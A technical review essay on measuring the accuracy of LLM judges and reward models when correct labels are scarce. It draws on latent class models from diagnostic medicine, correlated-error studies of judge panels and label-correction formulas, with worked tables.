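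A tuberculosis skin test can be positive in someone who has been infected with the bacterium but isn't ill. If both skin tests react to past infection, the hidden class is closer to "has been infected" than to "has tuberculosis", and a positive result in a healthy person with an old infection counts as a true positive.

*Determination of the performance of a novel diagnostic test for Clostridioides difficile* deals with this by using four classes. *C. difficile* can live in the gut harmlessly and causes disease through its toxins. Some tests detect the bacterium, others the toxin gene, and others the toxin itself. The four classes are people without the bacterium, people who carry a harmless strain, people who carry a strain with the toxin gene, and people with the toxin present. The paper scores each test on whether it detects its intended target.

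Asselineau and colleagues say that latent class models are popular for infections because the condition is clearly defined, with the bacterium either present or absent. What makes one response better than another is much less clear, so if every rater in a panel favors long answers, the latent class for "better" could partly mean "longer".

### The case for using the models anyway

Defenders of latent class models accept that the data alone may not be enough, so they add outside knowledge through Bayesian statistics. Researchers express what they know about each unknown as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then update it with the data. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* recommends this approach for models that are not identifiable. Its own analysis used earlier evidence about the sensitivity and specificity of the standard test.

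This method works as long as the prior is good, but a larger sample can't make up for a poor one. Suppose a reward model agrees with 82% of labels, and earlier audits have established that 10% of the labels are wrong. The model's true accuracy is a + e(2s − 1), where a is its agreement rate, e is the label error rate, and s is the fraction of wrong labels it disagrees with. That gives 88% if the model shares 20% of the label errors (s = 0.8) and 80% if it shares 60% (s = 0.4). If the prior only limits the shared-error rate to between 20% and 60%, the eight-point range will remain however many pairs the benchmark contains.

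When no reliable prior exists, researchers can fit several plausible models and report all the results. For the melioidosis data, they would report estimates of culture's sensitivity from 60% to 74%, depending on the assumed dependence structure. To guard against picking a convenient structure, researchers can choose it in advance based on how the tests work, which *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes as the ideal.

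Reporting standards help readers judge those choices. In 2017, Kostoulas and colleagues published STARD-BLCM, which adapts the usual checklist for diagnostic studies to Bayesian latent class models. Researchers who follow it state their priors and their assumptions about dependence between tests. A microbiologist who has never fitted one of these models can then object that two tests assumed to be independent detect the same protein.

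Some kinds of extra data can also reduce the reliance on assumptions. *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence*, which is mainly about wildlife diseases, recommends using more tests or more populations when the tests may be dependent. New tests help most if they work differently from the existing tests, because a fourth antibody test would probably repeat the mistakes of the other three. *Latent class analysis*, which is about diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, also discusses collecting gold-standard results for some patients. Even a small verified group provides direct evidence of how often the tests are wrong together, which agreement between the tests can't provide.

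## A panel of nine AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often AI judges are wrong together, using questions that 100 people had already answered. The panel had nine judges from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it reads two observations and picks the more plausible of two accounts of what happened between them, a task closer to choosing the better of two responses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset and counted the most common human answer as correct.

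### Counting nine judges as two

If nine judges make independent errors, their mistakes largely cancel when they vote. If they are copies of one judge, nothing cancels. The effective number of judges places a panel between these extremes. Suppose each judge's errors have variance v and every pair of judges has an error correlation of φ. The share of k judges who are wrong on an item then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while for n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

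effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the average correlation φ between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five of them are equivalent to 1.96. Adding judges can't raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the new judges make different mistakes.

Some of this correlation could arise because certain items are hard for everyone. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. The average correlation fell to 0.060. At that level, nine judges would be equivalent to about six independent ones. Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains only a small part of the correlation.

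Judges from different developers still made similar mistakes. Each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt or reordering the answer options had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

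### What independent judges would have scored

The effective number describes how much the votes vary, but it doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote. To estimate what that accuracy would be if the judges' errors were independent, Kohli simulated a panel of the same judges. For each correct answer, such as "contradiction", he counted how often each judge gave each possible answer, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. For each item, the simulation then drew the nine judges' votes independently from those rates and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times.

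The last column of the table is a replication on preference pairs:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Dawid-Skene model | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
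| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one and barely beat its best member. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have made the panel more accurate.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each judge's error rates without correct labels, closed about a tenth of the shortfall on AlphaNLI and made the result worse on MNLI. Weighting votes by accuracy gained 0.2 points at most, even though Kohli used the human labels to set the weights. A method that also takes the correlations into account reached 94.1% on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

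Kohli concludes that the votes don't contain enough independent information for any weighting to recover. That may be a little too strong, since all nine judges were wrong on only 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the other 949, at least one judge had the right answer, but it is hard to know which judge to believe on each item.

### The replication on preference pairs

The RewardBench result matters most for reward models. Kohli sampled 1,000 pairs from the benchmark's four categories in proportion to their size, randomized the order of the responses and used a standard prompt for comparing them. He chose the first RewardBench because GPT-4o and Claude had supplied some of the labels in RewardBench 2, which would have made the test circular.

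The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44, higher than on any of the inference datasets. The panel scored 6.8 points below the simulated one and 2.8 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Correlations between judges from the same company were 0.11 higher than those between other pairs, compared with 0.05 higher on MNLI. All nine judges leaned towards whichever response came first, even though the prompt included a warning against this.

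Wrong labels could explain part of the correlation. Land and Bikel found some in their audit of this benchmark, and when every judge rightly rejects a wrong label, the judges are counted as sharing a mistake. Suppose each judge disagrees with 10% of the labels, 3% of the labels are wrong and rejected by every judge, and the remaining disagreements are independent. The correlation would then be 0.28, and nine judges whose real errors were independent would count as only 2.8 independent judges. Even a panel that was always right would score 97%, below the simulated 99.5%. The true effective number on RewardBench is therefore probably above 2, but nobody can tell how far above without checking the labels.

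### When people disagree about the answer

The inference datasets have a similar weakness. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected the 100 labels per item. It took its MNLI and SNLI items from those on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, which makes many of them contested by design. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's "wrong" answer.

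Kohli's data allow two checks on how much ambiguity matters. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the AI panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and calculated their effective number in the same way, which came to 4.0 to 5.8. Because the draws are independent, only the items themselves can make these labels correlate. Ambiguity therefore reduces the effective size of a human panel by about half, and the AI panel's reduction was considerably larger.

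### Why an earlier study favored panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, recommended panels after testing three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, against GPT-4. The judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. This table gives their agreement with human verdicts, as Cohen's kappa, on three question sets:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
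|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, at about a seventh of the cost, though GPT-4 did much better on Natural Questions, at 0.725, when told not to overthink. The panel beat its best member by only a tiny margin on two sets and was slightly behind it on the third.

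These results are compatible with Kohli's. His nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel scored 72.0%. Voting helps when you don't know which judge is best, and the best judge can change with the task. Haiku led on two of Verga's question sets and Command R led on the other. But if one judge is well ahead, as on SNLI, the others can outvote it and make the result worse.

The reference answers probably helped too, because Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct reference answer makes up for much of what a judge doesn't know. *GPBam* (2026) cites a similar case, in which three models grading German law exams together agreed with expert marks better than the best of them did alone, provided they had the full grading context.

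Using judges from many model families also reduces the effect of favoritism, because each family's preference for its own responses affects only a few of the votes. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families preferred responses from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

The strongest evidence for panels comes from a different task. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models solved reasoning problems, and their most common answer was right more often than the answer picked by any of four trained reward models and verifiers. Accuracy kept rising as the panel grew. When a problem has many possible answers, two models that make independent errors will seldom give the same wrong answer, but two judges that are wrong about a preference pair always agree because there is only one wrong choice.

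### Newer judges

Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the calculation on the same three datasets with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Together, the 32 were equivalent to only 1.97 to 2.23 independent judges. By the same formula, this implies average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panel. Newer judges seem to be more alike, although the increase may partly be due to this pool having more models per company.

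Li and colleagues improved accuracy more by choosing which judges to include than by adding more judges. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two with models that ranked lower but made different mistakes. This raised accuracy by as much as 2.7 points. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain would probably be smaller on new items.

Extra votes from a single judge add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that when the same Qwen3 model judged preference pairs repeatedly, its errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset. Taking five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

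Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied when such agreement signals a correct answer. GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, barely below its overall error rate of 52%. Agreement was more useful for some other models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose consistent answers were wrong 20% of the time, compared with 37% overall.

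Agreement between models from different companies was not much more reliable. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. These samples are small, and a few of the official answers may be wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 finance items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

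The models in those two studies answered questions, but *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges. Each judge read the record of a coding agent's run and marked the agent's first mistake. The four main judges, all from OpenAI, fell into two groups. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs. The older GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed with each other on 21 runs and with the GPT-6 models on 9 to 16.

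Shen and colleagues could check these labels without asking anyone's opinion. They restarted the agent many times from just before and just after each marked step, to see whether its chance of success had dropped. For each GPT-6 judge, it had not dropped at 30 of the 46 steps marked in failed runs. Both also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. Anyone who used these two models to confirm each other would have seen 91% agreement on labels that were mostly unhelpful. (The task is harder than comparing two responses, and in most failed runs the agent's chances declined gradually, with no single decisive step.)

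The ranking of the judges also depended on the reference. When Shen and colleagues scored each judge by its agreement with other judges' labels, a small model, GPT-6 Luna, came first. When they scored by how much of the drop in success each judge had located, the two larger GPT-6 models led and Luna came fourth.

### What a unanimous label is worth

All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. If the judges had erred independently, about one unanimous answer in 5,000 would have been wrong, rather than one in eleven. The unanimous answers were still far more accurate than those of an average single judge, which had an error rate of 32%.

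Kohli's counts allow an estimate of how many of the remaining errors a reward model would repeat, with one of the judges standing in for it:

| Votes | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nine to none | 290 | 29 |
| Eight to one | 140 | 38 |

Each of the nine judges is scored against the unanimous verdicts of the other eight, and the results are averaged. The eight agree on about 339 items and are wrong on 33 of them. The ninth judge gives the same wrong answer on 29 of those 33, a shared-error rate of 87%. It agrees with 94% of the labels, but its true accuracy on these items is 86% to 87%, so using unanimous verdicts as labels makes its score seven or eight points too high. Requiring unanimity also selects easier items, as the two-judge filter in RewardBench 2 does, since the average judge is right on only 67.5% of the full set.

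The inflation may be smaller because some of the 29 unanimous "errors" are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. If half of the wrong labels were acceptable, the inflation would be about four points. It should be smaller still on clearer preference pairs, since the majority was wrong on at most 7.3% of the RewardBench pairs. If 3% of unanimous labels were wrong and the shared-error rate stayed the same, a reward model would score about two points too high, which is still enough to reorder closely matched reward models.

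Unanimous agreement is thus a reasonable way to find the easier items, but it is poor evidence that their labels are correct. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a different way to use a panel for checking facts. The method estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claim, and checks their approvals in those cases against outside evidence.

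## Estimating the accuracy of AI judges from their agreement alone

Kohli could measure how often his judges were wrong on the same item because 100 people had labeled each item. A developer with a new set of response pairs often has only the verdicts of a reward model and a few AI judges. Latent class models estimate accuracy from such verdicts, and the simplest one reduces to a short formula for preference pairs.

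### Three raters, three agreement rates

The earlier example with raters A, B and C used the same formula. For any two raters, let m be twice their agreement rate minus one. With the reward model as rater 1 and two judges as raters 2 and 3, independent errors give the reward model's accuracy, a₁, as

(2a₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

The formula assumes that the benchmark shows the responses in random order and that each rater is equally accurate whether the better response comes first or second. A shared position bias adds little error to the estimate, though. If two judges are each right 95% of the time when the first response is better and 85% of the time when the second is, they agree on 82.5% of pairs, compared with 82% for two unbiased judges with the same average accuracy.

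Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove a more general result for three judges that mark an AI agent's work as a success or a failure. Their theorem lets sensitivity and specificity differ and doesn't require knowing how many runs succeeded, but it does require each judge's rate of positive verdicts and a measure of how the three judges' verdicts vary together. It reduces to the formula above when half the true answers are positive and errors are symmetric.

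The table applies the formula to a reward model that is right on 80% of pairs and two judges that are each right on 90%:

| Shared errors | Reward model and judge 1 agree | Reward model and judge 2 agree | Judges agree | Estimate for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 74% | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| The judges share half their errors | 74% | 74% | 90% | 76.8% |
| The reward model shares 60% of judge 1's errors | 82% | 74% | 82% | 84.6% |
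| The reward model shares 60% of each judge's errors | 82% | 82% | 82% | 90% |

As in the earlier example, the formula overestimates the accuracy of the two raters who share errors and underestimates that of the third. In the third row, it gives the reward model and judge 2 the same accuracy, 84.6%, although their true accuracies are 80% and 90%. The reward model's raw score against judge 1, 82%, is closer to its true accuracy than the formula's estimate is.

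Errors shared between the judges and errors shared with the reward model push the formula's estimate of the reward model's accuracy in opposite directions and can cancel. If the judges share half their errors and the reward model shares about 34% of each judge's, the formula returns the correct 80% by luck. If the reward model always agrees with at least one of the two judges, the estimate is 100% or more. A reward model trained on both judges' labels might come close to agreeing that often.

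Shared errors, at the levels researchers have measured, are a bigger problem than sampling error. With 1,000 pairs and independent errors, the margin of error is about three points, only slightly wider than if the reward model were scored on 1,000 correct labels. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.44 between judges on RewardBench. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and their errors had that correlation, the formula would estimate their accuracy at 94.7%, missing nearly half of their mistakes.

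### What the agreement rates can't rule out

The agreement rates in the first row of the table could also arise if the reward model is right on every pair, each judge is right on only 74%, and the judges share about 65% of their errors. The reward model would still agree with each judge on 74% of pairs, the judges would still agree with each other on 82%, and all three would agree on the same number of pairs. All three raters do better than chance in this case, so assuming that they do doesn't rule it out.

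In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that if judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, the verdicts of a panel of any size are consistent with any share of truly positive items, from 0% to 100%. For example, the verdicts can't narrow down what share of comments is toxic, because they could be unrelated to the truth and still show the same pattern of agreement. Assuming that judges say "toxic" at least as often for toxic comments as for harmless ones doesn't help, because they could still say it equally often for both.

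Evidence from outside the panel does help. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 expert-labeled items, 65% of them toxic. GPT-4 labeled 56.2% of the items toxic, and the expert labels indicated that its sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its specificity at least 82.3%. These figures limit the true share of toxic items to between 46.8% and 74.4%. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were less accurate and didn't narrow the range.

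The same reasoning works for a reward model. If an audit showed that each judge is right on at least 90% of pairs, and the reward model agrees with each judge on 74%, the reward model's accuracy would be between 64% and 84%. The audit would therefore rule out a perfect reward model. The range is so wide because it doesn't depend on any assumption about shared errors.

Ameur and colleagues propose a compromise between assuming independence and assuming nothing. They set a limit, Γ, on how far the observed rates of agreement may differ from what independent errors would produce, and report every success rate consistent with that limit. In one simulated example, the true success rate was 52.5% and the independence estimate was 50.2%. The full limit, set from the simulation's known dependence, gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and half that limit gave 45.7% to 54.7%. Γ has to come from human labels,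 separate experiments, or a range chosen in advance, because it can't be determined from the three judges' verdicts.

The reward model with agreement rates of 74%, 74% and 82% has an accuracy between 75% and 82% if shared errors add at most four points to any of the three rates. If they could add up to eight points, as in the second and third rows of the table, the range is 70% to 85%.

In a second simulation, Ameur and colleagues used the independence estimate to measure an agent's success rate without labels. Its average error rose from 0.85 percentage points at the lowest level of dependence to 3.43 points as dependence grew. A method that also used human labels for a random 10% of the runs had an average error between 0.62 and 0.96 points throughout, so the method without labels was about as accurate only when its independence assumption roughly held. The study used partly synthetic data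 and no reward models, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to reward models.

Some of the dependence between judges' errors disappears when researchers compare runs of similar length. In an analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among an agent's shortest runs on web tasks, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Judges that are all less accurate on long runs will make mistakes on the same items even if their errors are independent at any given length. The three-judge theorem therefore applies separately to each kind of run. But in the public data, judges' errors were still clearly dependent among runs of similar length with the same outcome, including the errors of two judges built on the same underlying model.

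### Best and worst cases

Researchers can also work in the other direction and ask which scores are possible for a model of known accuracy. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, did this for radiology, where a language model reads doctors' reports and its labels become the reference for a diagnostic model. In their example, 3,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease. The labels have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the diagnostic model has 80% on both. The best case lines up the two sets of errors as far as possible, and the worst case keeps them apart:

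| | Worst case | Truth | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.8% | 80% | 91.2% |
| Specificity | 74.2% | 80% | 89.4% |
| Overall agreement with the labels | 70% | 80% | 90% |

(The paper prints 81.6% and 95.2% for the best case, because it divides by the number of patients the diagnostic model calls positive or negative. Its own formula divides by the number the labels call positive or negative, which gives the figures here.)

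The last row is the true accuracy plus or minus the labels' error rate, the same limit that applies to preference pairs. The error in measured sensitivity can be larger. If only 10% of patients have the disease and the labels have a specificity of 90%, a perfect diagnostic model appears to have a sensitivity of about 53%, even when the labels miss no one who is sick. If a model's true sensitivity is 95% and the labels' specificity is below 95%, even the highest possible measured sensitivity is below the true value.

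Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random trials for each setting and found that the scores were usually too low. In those trials the two sets of errors were independent, so the results provide little evidence about a diagnostic model that misreads the same cases as the labeler. The best-case column is more relevant to such a model.

### Adding the dependence to the model

Instead of setting a limit on the dependence, researchers can try to estimate it from the verdicts. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from the physics of magnets, in which neighboring atoms tend to point the same way. Let vⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. Given the truth about an item, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

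exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

The first sum covers single judges, and hⱼ measures how readily judge j votes yes. The second covers pairs of judges, and Wⱼₖ is their coupling. If every coupling is 0, the judges' errors are independent. With a coupling of 0.4, a yes from one judge multiplies the odds of a yes from the other by about 1.5, with the truth and the remaining votes held fixed.

Accounting for couplings between judges can reverse a verdict. In a constructed example, the first and third of three judges usually vote together, and the second usually differs from them. On one item, the first votes no and the other two vote yes, which is a very unusual split. The correct probability that the true answer is yes is 4%, but a method that assumes independence puts it at 97%, even though it has the correct accuracy for every judge.

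Adding judges doesn't always fix this. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a voting rule which assumes independent judges can keep making mistakes however many judges there are, even if each does better than chance. In their example, the judges vote as a block when the true answer is yes, usually for yes but sometimes for no. If half the items are truly yes and the block votes no on a fifth of those, the rule's error rate settles at 10%. The error rate of a method that uses the true couplings between judges approaches zero. Votes are less lopsided when the true answer is no, so the method can treat a very strong majority in either direction as a sign of yes.

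This trick wouldn't work for preference pairs in random order. If the judges have no position bias, we can't tell whether a block that prefers the first response is right or wrong. The couplings are then the same whichever response is better, and the best rule is a weighted vote. Modeling the couplings can still improve the weights and the accuracy estimates, but it can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

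The gains on real data were large. Ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek voted on whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate. No method saw the correct labels while estimating its weights:

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
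| Couplings the same for both answers | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Couplings differ by answer | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

This result is more encouraging than Kohli's, where weighting hardly helped. The tasks differ, and the questions here are yes-or-no. Judges can share a bias towards one answer on such questions, and couplings can correct that bias. The main comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which often beat the whole panel in Kohli's study.

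The estimated couplings were mostly stronger within a company:

| Average coupling | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic models | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Two Meta models | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| Two DeepSeek models | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |
| Models from different companies | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most strongly coupled pair on every task. But the difference between companies was slight for relevance, and the two DeepSeek models were less coupled on summaries than an average pair from different companies.

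A related model deals with repeated verdicts from a single judge. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models ten times each whether a response matched a reference answer, using 250 items and three prompts. On the easier of two test sets, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The usual latent class model treats them as ten independent verdicts, so when a judge nearly always repeats itself, the model estimates that the judge is nearly always right. Its 95% interval for how often the judge accepts wrong responses missed the true value in all 42 combinations of test set, judge and prompt.

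Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives every item its own probability of acceptance and adds one number for how strongly repeated verdicts correlate. On the easier test set, its intervals contained the true rate of wrong acceptances in 90% of settings. They were also 53 percentage points wide on average. Estimating the correlation takes at least five verdicts per item, and the method still fails when the verdicts are nearly identical. In simulations with ten verdicts, the judge's two error rates (for wrong and for correct responses) added up to 25%:

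| Correlation between repeated verdicts | Estimate assuming independence | Beta-binomial estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 6% |

The correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured on the easier test set ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the bad rows of this table are realistic. If a judge accepts the same wrong response ten times out of ten, its verdicts on that response don't reveal the mistake. The model can infer such mistakes only from the overall spread of the counts, and only if acceptance probabilities follow the assumed curve.

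### Rankings need fewer assumptions

A developer choosing between models may not need to know their exact accuracy. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies when AI judges can rank models correctly without any correct labels. For verdicts with two levels, such as correct and incorrect, one judge is enough if it does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every model it grades. The share of answers it accepts then rises with the true share of correct answers, even if nobody knows the error rates. If the judge may treat its own answers differently, the ranking requires only two judges and four models.

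With three or more levels, the order can be impossible to determine, even with unlimited data and a judge that treats every model alike. For example, suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, judge's scores | 40 | 18 | 42 | 2.02 |
| Model Y, judge's scores | 14 | 72 | 14 | 2.00 |
| Model X, if the judge marks a tenth of true 2s as 1s | 38 | 20 | 42 | 2.04 |
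| Model Y, if the judge marks a tenth of true 2s as 1s | 6 | 80 | 14 | 2.08 |

The scores are perfectly consistent with X being better, if the judge makes no mistakes, and with Y being better, if the judge is slightly too harsh on middling answers. This ambiguity is a reason to ask judges yes-or-no questions, or to have them pick one response from a pair.

Preference labels have two levels, but when reward models differ in accuracy, the condition of equal error rates can hold only if their errors are independent of the judge's. All reward models on a benchmark are scored against the same labels, so the judge's overall error rate is the same for each of them. If the judge erred more often where a reward model is wrong than where it is right, and at the same two rates for every reward model, a less accurate reward model would imply a higher overall error rate, which contradicts the shared labels.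 The earlier example of reward models A and B, where the worse one ranked first because it resembled the judge, violates the condition.

Vossler and colleagues don't expect the condition to hold exactly either. They use a Bayesian model with two adjustable priors. One describes how much the judge's behavior may vary from model to model, and the other describes how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. A researcher starts with no variation, then loosens the first prior and checks whether the ranking changes. On three of five benchmarks, the loosest setting gave almost the same order as the strictest, with a rank correlation above 0.95. The correlation was 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU Pro. Changing the other prior made almost no difference.

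The order itself hardly improved compared with simply averaging the judges' scores. The benefit was in the intervals. On the science benchmark GPQA, the 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for bootstrap intervals, which account only for the luck of which questions were sampled. On Omni-MATH the figures were 74% and 37%, so doubt about the judges widened the intervals but not enough. (The "true" Omni-MATH ranks also came from AI judges, this time with a reference answer to compare against.)

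### What it would take for reward models

Of these methods, only the independence model closely resembles one that researchers have run on reward models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines 33 reward models and AI judges into a system called Weaver. Weaver turns each score into a vote for correct or incorrect and discards the weakest raters. It then searches for the accuracies that best reproduce how often each pair of raters agrees, assuming their errors are independent. It gets the share of responses that are correct from correct labels for about 1% of the questions, often only 5 to 10 questions.

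Weaver used the estimated accuracies to pick one of 100 responses that Llama 3.3 70B had written to each question. Its picks were right 87.7% of the time on average over four benchmarks. The most common answer was right 72.2% of the time, and the best possible picks would have reached 91.9%. The estimates were therefore good enough to make useful weights, but they may not have been close to the reward models' true accuracies. For example, if two raters are near copies, their estimated accuracies will be too high and their votes will count twice, but the correct response may still win. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of extra raters to shared biases on hard questions.

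A reward model's scores are easier to turn into votes for preference pairs, because the response with the higher score gets the vote. The beta-binomial model would be useful only for reward models that write out a verdict, since reward models that output a number give the same number every time for the same input.

Estimating couplings would require more than three raters. With symmetric errors, three raters provide three independent numbers, just enough to estimate their three accuracies. Five provide 15, exactly enough for five accuracies and ten couplings. Six provide 31 for 21 unknowns, so six is the smallest panel with numbers left over to check the fit. Even then, the data may not determine all the couplings, and Balasubramanian and colleagues haven't proved that their fitting procedure finds the right ones.

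Researchers could test all of this without collecting new labels. Land and Bikel's audit included reward models and covered benchmarks where a program or a person had checked some of the labels. Researchers could hide those labels, estimate each reward model's accuracy from the verdicts alone, and compare the estimates with the accuracy on the checked items. They could repeat this with judges from the reward model's own family and from other families to see how much the choice of judges matters.

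To use such an estimate on new material, a developer would still need some human labels to find out how many errors the reward model and the judges share. If a judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, 500 labeled pairs contain only about 50 of its mistakes, which is enough to measure the shared-error rate to within about 14 points. With the same 500 labels, the developer could also measure the reward model's accuracy directly, to within about 3.5 points if that accuracy is 80%.

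## Correcting AI labels with a small human-labelled sample

A developer with 500 human-labeled pairs and thousands of AI labels can use both, because the human labels also measure how much the AI labels distort a score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, shows how to do this for AI judges that mark single responses as correct or incorrect.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

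Let Se be the judge's sensitivity, here the share of correct responses it accepts, and Sp its specificity, the share of incorrect responses it rejects. If a language model answers a share a of the questions correctly, the judge accepts on average a share

p = a × Se + (1 − a) × (1 − Sp)

of its responses. Solving for a gives

a = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues mostly use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If the language model is right half the time, this judge accepts 45 correct and 15 incorrect responses in every 100, giving a raw score of 60%, which the formula corrects to 50%. Without the correction, this judge's scores are too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for models that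 are right more often.

Developers rarely know Se and Sp, so they have people label some responses that the judge has also marked. This step is called calibration. The responses that people call correct give an estimate of the sensitivity, and the rest give an estimate of the specificity. The variance of the corrected score is then roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + a² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

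where n is the number of responses that only the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the calibration sample. The square root, times 1.96, gives the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval, apart from some adjustments for small samples. More AI verdicts shrink only the first term. The denominator is 0.36 for the example judge, which nearly triples the variance.

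With 1,000 AI verdicts and 100 human labels of each kind, the margin in this example is about 10 points. Unlimited AI verdicts would only reduce it to 9. If people instead labeled 200 random responses and the developer ignored the judge, the margin would be 7 points.

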